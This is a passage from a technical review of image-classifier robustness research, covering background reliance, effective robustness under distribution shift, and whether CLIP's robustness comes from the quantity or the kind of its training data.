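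CounterAnimal, a data set from 2024, tests image-text models on real photographs instead of composite images. Its pictures come from the nature-observation website iNaturalist and cover 45 of ImageNet's animal classes. One part shows each animal in a common setting, such as a polar bear on snow, and the other in a less common one, such as a polar bear on dirt. Models consistently do better on the common part, which the data set's creators attributed to reliance on scenery. The large CLIP model's accuracy is 15.0 points lower on the less common part. AlphaCLIP, a variant that also accepts a mask marking the region of interest, scores 79.0% on the common part and 62.0% on the other, a difference of 17.0 points.

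If scenery caused the whole gap, removing it should close the gap. Rubinstein and colleagues used a segmentation program to find the animal, replaced everything else with grey, and cropped the picture. CLIP's gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They concluded that the pictures in the uncommon part are also harder for other reasons, and estimated this extra difficulty at 8 to 10 points.

They also cite AlphaCLIP, whose gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points when it received the mask. This is weaker evidence, because AlphaCLIP receives the mask alongside the complete picture, so the scenery can still affect the answer. The grey backgrounds are a better test, and there scenery accounts for somewhat less than half of CLIP's gap. Their program picked the mask that gave the true class the highest probability, which no practical system could do, but a method that did not use the true class left nearly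 the same gap (8.8 points). Even grey backgrounds can't separate the causes completely, because a setting also affects the animal's own pixels through light, posture and whatever partly covers it.

Results from a newer image-text model, SigLIP2, support the reply. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) found that it scored 95.5% on the common part of CounterAnimal and 89.4% on the uncommon part. Cropping each picture to the animal narrowed the gap only from 6.1 points to 5.8. The researchers had expected a large improvement on the uncommon part. They blame the result partly on animals that are hard to locate, such as thin spiders, and partly on faults in how the data set was built. However, their crops were rectangles, so some background remained around the animal.

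A well-pretrained network can still learn a new shortcut in later training. Janouskova and colleagues trained ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, further on Spawrious, an artificial set of dog pictures in which each breed has its own type of background. The network scored 99.9% on held-out pictures with the same pairings of breed and background, but 43.2% on test pictures with different pairings. When they trained and tested it on crops of the dogs instead, it scored 91.3%. SigLIP2, which was not trained on Spawrious and so could not learn its pairings, scored 95.3% on the uncropped test pictures.

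A similar contrast appears on Hard ImageNet, a group of 15 ImageNet classes with very predictable surroundings. ConvNeXt V2 scored 97.3% on the original test pictures but 81.3% on a new set with unusual backgrounds, while SigLIP2 scored 95.3% and 96.2%. However, the two models differ in size, training objective and data, and only ConvNeXt V2 was trained on these classes in particular, so the comparison cannot show that the web data caused the difference.

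### ImageNet-OOC1k: a graded mismatch

ImageNet-9 and CounterAnimal divide backgrounds into a few groups. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) instead measured accuracy as the background became steadily less like the object's usual one. They built their test, ImageNet-OOC1k, from ImageNet validation photographs with hand-checked outlines of the objects. They erased the object from 1,137 photographs, filled the hole with plausible scenery using an image-editing program, and inspected every result. They also cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes.

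To place an object and a background on a scale, they needed a distance between classes. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights $u_i$ for each class $i$. Classes whose lists point in similar directions respond to similar pictures, so

$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

is small for related classes and large for unrelated ones. Bersch and colleagues averaged this distance over ten networks, after putting the networks on a common scale. For each background, they ranked all the other classes by distance from the class that had originally stood there. If the background came from a photograph of a hen, other birds rank near the top of its list.

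They pasted objects onto 260 of the backgrounds at random positions to make 953,862 pictures, then tested 35 networks on them, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and one CLIP model. Every network became less accurate as the distance grew. Top-1 accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the 25 farthest classes than for the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

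In pasted pictures, something other than the scenery might change with distance. The measured properties, such as the object's size and position, hardly changed. Bersch and colleagues still found a drop of 9.9 points after also allowing for some backgrounds and cut-outs being harder than others, and a further check on visible edges around the objects made almost no difference.

The drop reappeared when they took the weights from classifiers fitted on top of networks trained without labels, so it does not depend on the ten original networks. The choice of distance matters more. When they ranked classes by how alike their photographs look, accuracy first fell and then rose, ending about two points higher than it began. Distances in the WordNet hierarchy also gave a U-shaped curve. The steady decline therefore holds for classes that classifiers place far apart. Nobody has checked whether people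 would order the backgrounds in the same way.

The decline is also an average across backgrounds, and on 76 of the 260 backgrounds accuracy tended to rise with distance. Natural scenes caused most of the strong declines, while the exceptions were more often streets, rooms and other human settings. One possible reason is that forests and seas appear with a narrower range of objects than rooms do, but Bersch and colleagues do not settle whether this is the cause.

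Larger models did better, but only up to a point. In the basic family of vision transformers, the small version lost 14.2 points, the medium one 8.8 and the large one 9.4. These figures use distances from other networks' weights. Cutting the picture into coarser patches raised the medium version's loss to 14.0 points, close to the small version's. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that the drop disappears in larger models.

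Bersch and colleagues also tested networks on the backgrounds with no object in them. Six representative networks identified the missing object correctly in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. A quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing one, about nine times as many as chance would produce. Scores on empty backgrounds were highest for the more recent networks of the BEiT and ConvNeXt families and lower for CLIP and older convolutional networks. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues had likewise found that as networks improved on ImageNet, they also got better at guessing the object from the background.

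### The object detected but outweighed

A network may classify a picture by its background because it never learned to recognise the object, or because it recognises the object but gives the background more weight. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations using Waterbirds, an artificial data set from 2019 made of cut-out birds pasted onto landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The landscape matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures. Only 240 show a mismatch, and the rarer of the two mismatched combinations has 56 pictures. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and landscape the network handles worst.

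Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on different versions of this set. They tested each trained model on pictures of birds with landscapes behind them and with a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy with landscapes | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Landscape matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
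| Landscape always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The copy in the third row was trained without any pictures of birds in mismatched landscapes, and on some of those pictures it did worse than random guessing. When the landscape was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a copy trained only on birds with no landscape behind them. So it had learned what it needed to recognise the birds, but the landscape had more influence on its answers.

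This suggests a fix that needs little retraining. A classifier's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum, $s_k(x)=w_k\cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from picture $x$. Kirichenko and colleagues left the earlier layers unchanged and replaced the weights $w_k$ with new ones fitted on a small set of pictures with equal numbers of all four combinations. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly better than a leading method that retrains the whole network to do well on the worst group. Accuracy averaged over the training mix fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the landscape was informative there. Refitting the last layer also reduced background errors on ImageNet-9, with a small loss of accuracy on the original photographs.

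This result may depend on pretraining, because ImageNet contains many birds and the network may already have learned its bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a second experiment without pretraining, on pictures with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the class, the trained networks did not use the bottom half. Retraining the last layer still allowed them to recognize the harder object when it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a car or a truck, so a perfect shortcut can keep a network from learning a difficult object properly.

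Some shortcuts lie in earlier layers. When an image's surface texture and shape point to different classes, networks trained on ImageNet tend to go by texture, and ResNet-50 follows shape in only 21% of such cases. Fitting a new last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%.

Bersch and colleagues looked for outweighed objects inside a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Besides its 196 patches, this network has a summary, a list of numbers that combines information from all of them. The output layer computes the network's answer from the summary, but it can also be applied to each patch to get a separate answer. In what they call "found-but-lost" cases, many patches give the correct class but the network's answer is wrong. Through most of the network, the patches and the summary both move towards the correct class.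 In the final layer before the output layer, the patches continue to do so, but the summary moves away from it.

The correct class is among the network's top five guesses in 98.7% of found-but-lost cases, usually in second place. A simple rule could correct many of these errors. It switches the top two guesses if their scores are similar and the patches classified as the second form a tighter cluster than those classified as the first, unless the two classes are closely related. On 75,000 pictures, the rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and made 456 correct answers wrong. It also happened to fix some other errors, and overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The gain on new pictures would probably be smaller, because Bersch and colleagues chose the rule's thresholds on the same pictures they tested it on.

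As backgrounds grew less suitable, most of the additional errors were cases in which few patches, if any, named the object. Found-but-lost cases became only a little more common. This seems to conflict with the Waterbirds results, but the two measurements differ. Bersch and colleagues read the patches through the network's existing last layer, which is the layer Kirichenko and colleagues had to replace before the network gave the bird features enough weight. Patches might therefore hold usable information about an object that the original weights do not pick up. Telling waterbirds from landbirds is also easier than choosing among 1,000 classes.

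An alternative to reweighting is to cut the object out of the image before classifying it. In experiments by Rubinstein and colleagues, this raised the large CLIP model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%, and its accuracy on ImageNet-9's random backgrounds from 91.9% to 95.2%. Those results again depend on using the true label to choose the right mask. When the mask was chosen without the label, accuracy on Waterbirds rose only to 86.8%, and accuracy on ImageNet-9 fell below its original level, to 88.6%. Current programs can outline the objects in a picture quite well, but picking out the one to classify is still difficult.

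### Context as a help

Removing the background also removes useful information. In experiments by Bersch and colleagues, placing objects on black, white or random-noise backgrounds lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs. The difference in accuracy between the most and least suitable backgrounds was about as large.

This probably overstates how much the background helps, because networks trained on ordinary photographs have not been trained on objects against black. ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, allows a fairer comparison. A network trained on ordinary photographs scored 86.0% on such photographs and 63.2% on objects against black. A network trained on objects against black scored 84.2% on them, so removing the background from both training and test images lowered accuracy by less than two points. However, nine broad classes are easy to tell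 apart without the background, and it could help more with 1,000 classes.

Janouskova and colleagues trained separate networks on full ImageNet pictures and on crops of the labelled object. The network trained on crops was 85.6% accurate, against 82.4% for the one trained on full pictures. But the cropping program used the true label to find the object, so when a picture contained several objects, the crop showed which one the label referred to. On pictures whose labels earlier studies agree on, both networks scored 92.0%. Cropping therefore seems to have helped by resolving ambiguous labels, and for clear pictures, removing the background, which can provide useful context or mislead, made no net difference.

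Context helps when the object is ambiguous. A small dark shape on a lead beside a person is probably a dog, and fungi that look alike may grow in different habitats. For a large set of fungus photographs, Janouskova and colleagues combined the network's answer with a written record of the habitat. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 47.3% for complete pictures, and from 44.0% to 48.2% for crops. The gain with complete pictures shows that the network was not already getting all the useful information about the surroundings from the image.

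They argue from this that classifiers should assess the object separately and then combine the result with the context, instead of suppressing the background. Combining any two networks tends to raise accuracy, so this claim needs a control, which they provide on Hard ImageNet. Two networks trained on objects scored 97.9% together, whereas an object network and a background network scored 99.0%, with about half as many errors. However, the background network received the object's outline. On the fungus photographs, by contrast, two ordinary networks together scored about 48%, as did an ordinary network combined with a crop network.

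### A smaller gap, or only fewer errors?

The background gap has shrunk in percentage points. That could happen even if networks rely on scenery as much as ever. In the formula at the start of this section, scenery adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. If networks get better at recognising objects and treat scenery as before, fewer pictures are close enough for the scenery to decide, and the gap narrows along with the overall error. It is therefore useful to compare the odds of an error on the two kinds of background. With error rates $e_{\text{other}}$ and $e_{\text{match}}$, the factor by which an unsuitable background multiplies those odds is

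$$R=\frac{e_{\text{other}}/(1-e_{\text{other}})}{e_{\text{match}}/(1-e_{\text{match}})}.$$

A network that ignores scenery has $R=1$. The published accuracies give the following values.

| Test and network | Error, matching or common background | Error, other background | Gap in points | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, least accurate of five trained on the nine classes | 23.8% | 45.8% | 22.0 | 2.7 |
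| ImageNet-9, most accurate of the same five | 9.0% | 22.0% | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet-9, least accurate of five trained on ImageNet | 30.3% | 43.9% | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-9, most accurate of the same five | 14.6% | 22.4% | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| CounterAnimal, AlphaCLIP | 21.0% | 38.0% | 17.0 | 2.3 |
| CounterAnimal, SigLIP2 | 4.5% | 10.6% | 6.1 | 2.5 |

In each pair the gap shrinks by 40% or more, while $R$ hardly changes. The five designs trained on the nine classes are especially informative because they shared their training data. Their gaps range from 12.6 to 22.0 points, but their $R$ stays between 2.7 and 2.9. Better architectures reduced errors without making the networks depend less on scenery, as measured by $R$.

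Results on ImageNet-OOC1k are similar and cover a longer period. The 35 networks tested include designs from ResNet (2015) to ConvNeXt V2 (2023). Bersch and colleagues report fitted slopes which imply that the odds of an error are 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with the farthest backgrounds as with the nearest, depending on the network.

Changing the training pictures had a much larger effect. For ResNet-50, $R$ was 2.9 after training on the nine classes, 1.4 after training on all of ImageNet, and 1.0 after training on random backgrounds. With four times as many photographs of the same kind, $R$ rose from 2.4 to 2.9, even though the gap in percentage points fell.

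It is harder to tell whether web-scale data have reduced the dependence on backgrounds. On CounterAnimal, $R$ is no lower for SigLIP2 than for AlphaCLIP. But the two results come from different research groups, one of which averaged over classes, and much of the difference between common and uncommon settings in CounterAnimal has causes other than the background. On Hard ImageNet, SigLIP2 does no worse when the background is unusual.

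## Did robustness to unfamiliar images come from more data or from different data?

Besides having an unusual background, a test picture can differ from the training pictures by being a drawing, a view from an odd angle, or a photograph chosen by different people. Image-text models such as CLIP handle these changes far better than networks trained on ImageNet, but their training pictures are both more numerous and different in kind. In experiments that separate these two factors, the added robustness comes mostly from the difference in kind. More pictures of the same kind raise accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images together.

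### A second ImageNet test set

Image recognition models score lower even on a careful copy of the ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues built such a copy, ImageNetV2, in 2019 by repeating the steps that had produced the validation set. They collected Flickr photographs from about the same period, and at least ten crowd workers judged whether each one showed its intended class. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who said it did. The workers also judged some of the original validation photographs, which had an average selection frequency of 0.71. Recht and colleagues chose ten new pictures per class to match the originals' frequencies and removed mislabelled ones by hand. The final 10,000 pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.73.

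Top-1 accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. AlexNet went from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best network of 2018 from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and their results lay close to a straight line. In percentages,

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2.$$

The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new test pictures than the older ones did. If researchers had achieved much of their progress by tuning networks to the old pictures, the newest networks should have lost the most. Such tuning is therefore an unlikely cause of the drop, although it could still have contributed equally to every network's drop.

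Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were a little harder. They built two more test sets from the same candidates, using pictures that workers had ticked more often. Accuracy was only 3.2 points below the original level on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.85, and 2.1 points above it on the set with 0.93. Accuracy therefore varies by about 14 points across the three new sets, even though all have correct labels. The match between the selection frequencies of 0.73 and 0.71 may also be less exact than it looks. With only about ten votes per picture, a high frequency is partly luck, and the chosen pictures would probably score lower in a repeat vote.

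Recht and colleagues read the slope above one as a sign that more accurate networks are also more robust. But robustness shows no improvement when measured by the odds of an error, as the previous section did for backgrounds. Moving to ImageNetV2 multiplies AlexNet's odds of an error by 1.7 and those of the best 2018 network by 1.9.

### Why the results form a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of the line, as an illustration rather than a proven explanation. Each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each network has a skill $s$, and the network classifies the picture correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $Z$ is a standard normal variable, then

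$$\text{acc}=P(Z+\tau\le s)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to the accuracy gives a quantity that increases linearly with skill. This holds for any test set of this kind, so plotting the transformed accuracies on two such sets against each other also gives a straight line.

In this model, a single number, the network's general skill, determines how well it does on both easy and hard pictures. A network well off the line must therefore be better at some kinds of picture than its general skill would predict.

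### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned distance from the line into a measure. They give the example of a network that scores 80% on the usual test and 75% on a shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy, but that may only reflect its higher accuracy in general. To remove this influence, they subtract the shifted accuracy that an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy would have:

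$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{2}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{1}(f)\big).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the usual test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is the line. The result $\rho$ is the network's effective robustness. Taori and colleagues fitted the line to 78 networks trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, after converting accuracies to log-odds:

$$\log\frac{\beta(a)}{1-\beta(a)}=m\log\frac{a}{1-a}+c.$$

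If the slope $m$ is 1, the shift multiplies every network's odds of an error by the same factor, $e^{-c}$. That factor is $R$ from the previous section, so the architectures that left $R$ almost unchanged on ImageNet-9 added no effective robustness there.

High effective robustness isn't useful if a method achieves it by lowering accuracy everywhere. For example, a classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy when the pictures change. Taori and colleagues therefore also compared each modified network with its unmodified version on the shifted pictures. One test used short runs of video frames and scored each network on its worst frame. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on it than the ordinary ResNet-50.

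### 204 networks and a few exceptions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks, including 86 designed or trained to be robust and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet provides. Almost all lay near the line. Those that withstood artificial noise and blur did little better than expected on ImageNetV2 (the correlation was 0.24).

Among the more accurate networks, the main exceptions were trained on extra data, and their advantage was small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached 1.5 points, and EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million pictures from Google's JFT collection, reached 1.1. A ResNet-101 trained on the same collection was 0.2 points below the line, so hundreds of times as many pictures were evidently not enough by themselves to put a network above it.

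To test directly whether the amount of data matters, Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second. Networks trained on fewer photographs were less accurate, but their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Reducing the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125 gave the same result. However, random fractions of ImageNet contain the same kinds of picture as the whole. Taori and colleagues also note that size might matter only above ImageNet's scale, which these experiments did not reach.

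Results on artworks were more mixed. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Extra data gave up to 29.1 points of effective robustness on this test set. But one adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points without extra data, and a combination of heavy image alterations during training reached 11.2. Changing how a network is trained can therefore help with some shifts, even without extra photographs.

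### CLIP against a ResNet-101

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first model to score far above the line on many test sets at once. It trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web and classified the test pictures from written class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. The comparison below pairs CLIP's best version, a vision transformer, with a ResNet-101 of equal ImageNet accuracy.

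| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original validation photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs chosen by the same steps | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | Objects on varied backgrounds, rotated, from odd viewpoints | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
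| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Scores in different rows are not directly comparable. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 200 classes each, and ObjectNet shares 113 with ImageNet, so models have fewer wrong answers to choose from. That is how CLIP can score higher on the artworks in ImageNet-R than on ImageNet.

The difference on ImageNet-A is inflated because the test contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, selected from labelled images on Flickr and other sites. Suppose three networks are equally accurate, each misclassifying 240 photographs from the same set of 1,000, and the first network's 240 mistakes become a new test. The first network will score zero. A similar network that shares nine tenths of those mistakes will score 10%. An unrelated network whose mistakes are independent of the first network's will score 76%.

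ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs, so it probably makes many of the same mistakes. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The 74-point difference therefore reflects how the test was made more than how well CLIP recognizes hard photographs.

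The other differences are also large, and copies of test pictures in the training data explain little of them. CLIP's developers searched for such copies in 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The copies rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. ObjectNet had no overlap, because its photographs are newer than CLIP's training data.

### Captions, prompts and the training objective

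CLIP differs from a ResNet-101 in far more than its data. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the written class names used at test time, and the contrastive objective, which rewards a model for matching an image with its own caption rather than with others. CLIP's developers had already found that architecture and model size did not affect their models' robustness.

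To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one network to match the photographs with these captions and another, with the same image-processing architecture, to predict their class labels. The caption-trained network reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label-trained one 48.7%, but their effective robustness was similar and far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption training with the text-processing part of OpenAI's trained CLIP raised accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

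They then did the reverse with YFCC-15M, a collection of 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training does produce robustness. They trained a vision transformer on the pictures alone, using a method that treats two altered copies of one picture as a match. The final training stage required class labels, so for that stage they kept only the 1.7 million pictures whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. The model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

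So captions did not make a network trained on ImageNet's pictures robust, while a network trained on YFCC's pictures was robust with almost no use of language. Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred variations of the written class names, and some raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would have. Networks trained on ImageNet with other contrastive objectives showed little or no effective robustness.

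That leaves the source and number of pictures as possible explanations. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number by citing earlier work, including the experiments with random fractions of ImageNet, rather than by testing larger sets themselves. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes from a "more diverse training distribution". Their experiments show that the source matters, but not that diversity is the reason, because YFCC differs from ImageNet in other ways too. The networks they trained were also much less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP.

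*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) tested a wider range of models, and its results support the finding that robustness depends on the source of the training data. For every architecture tested, CLIP models trained on any of six web collections were more robust than those trained on captioned ImageNet pictures. The models trained on ImageNet pictures typically lost more than half their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted test sets.

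### Mixing sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Quality Not Quantity* that adding a second source of pictures usually doesn't make CLIP models more robust, which suggests that diversity as such isn't what made CLIP robust. They trained CLIP models that used a ResNet-50 to process images on six collections of 5 to 15 million captioned pictures. They varied the amount of data and the length of training to obtain a separate line for each collection.

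On ImageNetV2, models trained on any of the six collections fell on the same line. On the other tests, the best collection varied. Pictures from the stock-photo agency Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches. RedCaps, mostly photographs from the discussion site Reddit, gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, taken from web pages, did well on artworks, as did Shutterstock and another web collection. Wikipedia pictures were not clearly better despite their careful selection.

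Nguyen and colleagues then combined YFCC and LAION. With 7.5 million pictures from each, the results fell on a line between the lines for each collection alone. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Averaging the class scores of two models, one trained on each collection, gave about the same line as training one model on both.

They also combined all 15 million pictures from each collection, doubling the total. The new models lay on almost the same line as those trained on half as many pictures in the same proportions. Both mixtures were more than ten times as large as ImageNet, so this partly answers the concern that dataset size might matter only above ImageNet's scale. But the experiment tested only one doubling, and CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures, far more than either mixture contained.

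Adding the weaker source therefore diluted the effect of the stronger one. This evidence suggests that diversity helps when it adds the kinds of images found in the test, and otherwise just takes up space in the training set.

### Removing lookalikes and removing styles

ImageNet's crowd workers had instructions to avoid drawings and paintings, but web collections contain plenty of both. CLIP may therefore do well on sketches because it has trained on them. To test this, researchers removed pictures from web data and retrained the model.

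Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, worked with LAION-400M, a public collection built for reproducing CLIP. They measured how alike two pictures are by comparing the lists of numbers that a CLIP model produces for them. For a test picture $t$ and a training set $D$, the similarity to the nearest training picture is

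$$s(t,D)=\max_{x\in D}\,\text{sim}(t,x).$$

LAION's pictures were more similar than ImageNet's to the sketches and artworks, while ImageNet's training pictures were more similar to its validation photographs. LAION contained near-copies of 3.1% of the sketches, and ImageNet of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose nearest training picture had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a copy in LAION.

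This correlation might arise because common, easily recognised sketches have more lookalikes in the training data. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with 199 million LAION pictures, removed 50, 100 or 150 million, and trained a new model each time. Removing the pictures most like the test set lowered accuracy much faster than removing pictures at random. Removing the 100 million or so least like it raised accuracy slightly above that of the model trained on all 199 million.

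So half of this collection did not help on this test. The researchers also selected 100 million pictures that resembled six test sets at once, and a CLIP model trained on them performed about as well as one trained on all 199 million. But choosing them required access to the test pictures, so the method cannot prepare a model for an unforeseen shift.

Their main experiment removed far fewer pictures than the earlier cuts. For each test picture, such as a sketch, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar, so that LAION had no closer match than ImageNet. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures lost some accuracy on some tests, but their overall accuracy remained high. Near-copies therefore can't explain most of CLIP's lead over ImageNet-trained networks.

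The deletion was specific to individual test pictures and could leave many other sketches in place. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) made a broader cut, removing sketches and other renditions altogether. It sorted LAION pictures into about 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions, then compared CLIP trained on the photographs alone with CLIP trained on an equal number of unsorted LAION pictures. The photograph-only models were significantly worse on renditions at every training size. Replacing some of the photographs with renditions, while keeping the total fixed, again showed that accuracy on renditions depends largely on having renditions in the training data.

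The two findings are compatible. CLIP can recognise a sketch without having trained on one that closely resembles it, but its training data must include renditions in general. It is less clear how far training on renditions of one class helps with another. A model might combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketched dog, or it might need other sketched dogs. Settling this would take a training set with sketches of some classes and only photographs of the rest, because removing lookalikes or the whole style cannot distinguish between the two possibilities.

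### Traces of cameras and compression

Web pictures also introduce their own shortcuts. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that people can't normally see, such as those left by a camera model or by JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking photograph files. In LAION, pictures with captions about football tend to come from longer lenses than pictures of plots of land, and a network can use the traces of such settings as a clue to the subject.

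To measure sensitivity to compression, Stojnić and colleagues compressed a test picture and the training pictures of its own class with one setting, and the training pictures of all other classes with another. They then reversed the arrangement, so that the test picture's compression matched the wrong classes. A network that ignored compression would classify equally well both times. Networks trained on the full ImageNet were more sensitive to compression than versions of the same four architectures trained on the usual 1,000 categories. The link between category and compression is also stronger in the full set. The training recipes differed slightly, but the larger data set clearly did not remove the problem.

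A second experiment held the number of pictures fixed. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures each from LAION pictures with camera records. One set kept the natural link between subject and camera settings, one strengthened it and one weakened it. The CLIP model trained on the stronger link was more prone to errors caused by the camera and worse at recognising subjects. The model trained on the weaker link recognised subjects best.

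Training methods also affected how sensitive models were to compression and cameras. Randomly changing colours, blurring pictures and converting some to grey during training greatly reduced sensitivity to both. DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels or captions, uses the same alterations and is among the least sensitive large models. Adding a layer trained to hide compression settings also reduced the sensitivity of already trained models, including CLIP and SigLIP.

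### Two ways to rise above the line

A network can have high effective robustness because it does well on shifted pictures, or because it scores lower on ImageNet than its abilities would allow. A network trained on ImageNet learns that data set's peculiarities, such as its labelling conventions, which helps on the original test but not elsewhere. CLIP lacks this advantage when it classifies from written class names.

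ImageNetV2 gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because it consists of ordinary photographs, so unusual styles should have little effect. CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet. At that accuracy, the line found by Recht and colleagues predicts 64.4% on ImageNetV2, but CLIP scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness was 5.7 points. Its developers then fitted a new last layer on ImageNet's training photographs, leaving the image features unchanged. Accuracy rose to 85.4% on ImageNet and 75.9% on ImageNetV2. The line, extended slightly past the networks used to fit it, predicts 74.6% on ImageNetV2. About three quarters of CLIP's apparent robustness on ImageNetV2 therefore disappeared once it, too, had learned from ImageNet, leaving 1.3 points.

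The same change lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on artworks, from 88.9% to 84.2%, by 3.8 points on ObjectNet, and by 2.8 on sketches. These losses are small next to CLIP's leads over ResNet-101, so CLIP kept most of what it had learned about such pictures. But a network trained on ImageNet to 85.4% accuracy would also beat ResNet-101 on them. Measured against the line, the adapted CLIP was only about as robust as the best earlier networks. *Interpreting CLIP* reports that retraining the whole model on ImageNet also lowers robustness but leaves a significant amount.

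Within the range researchers have tested, the quantity of data accounts for almost none of the effective robustness. More data still improves accuracy along the line, where one more point on ImageNet brings about 1.1 on ImageNetV2. In practice, a larger collection also includes more pictures of less common kinds. An estimated 8% to 14% of the 199 million pictures in deduplicated LAION are renditions. That is 16 to 28 million pictures, at least twelve times as many as in ImageNet's whole training set. This coverage probably explains most of CLIP's lead on artworks and sketches. For ObjectNet, the source of the training pictures clearly matters, but nobody has isolated the relevant property in the same way.

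Whether coverage should count as robustness depends on what the term is used for. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it is unclear which pictures are familiar to a model trained on general web data, so they call a model robust if its accuracy differs little between two related test sets, whatever the reason. CLIP is robust by that definition, and someone who needs a classifier for drawings has no reason to care whether it learned from drawings. The definition is less useful for predicting errors on a kind of picture that the training data lack. The experiment without renditions suggests that accuracy would drop substantially on such pictures. CLIP's accuracy also falls by 15 points on CounterAnimal's less common settings, which is another reason not to expect its results on ImageNet's variants to hold everywhere.

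Testing robustness in this stricter sense requires knowing which images a model was trained on. OpenAI has not released CLIP's 400 million training images, so the experiments that removed lookalikes and styles had to use new models trained on LAION.

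## How much did new architectures contribute when the data are held fixed?

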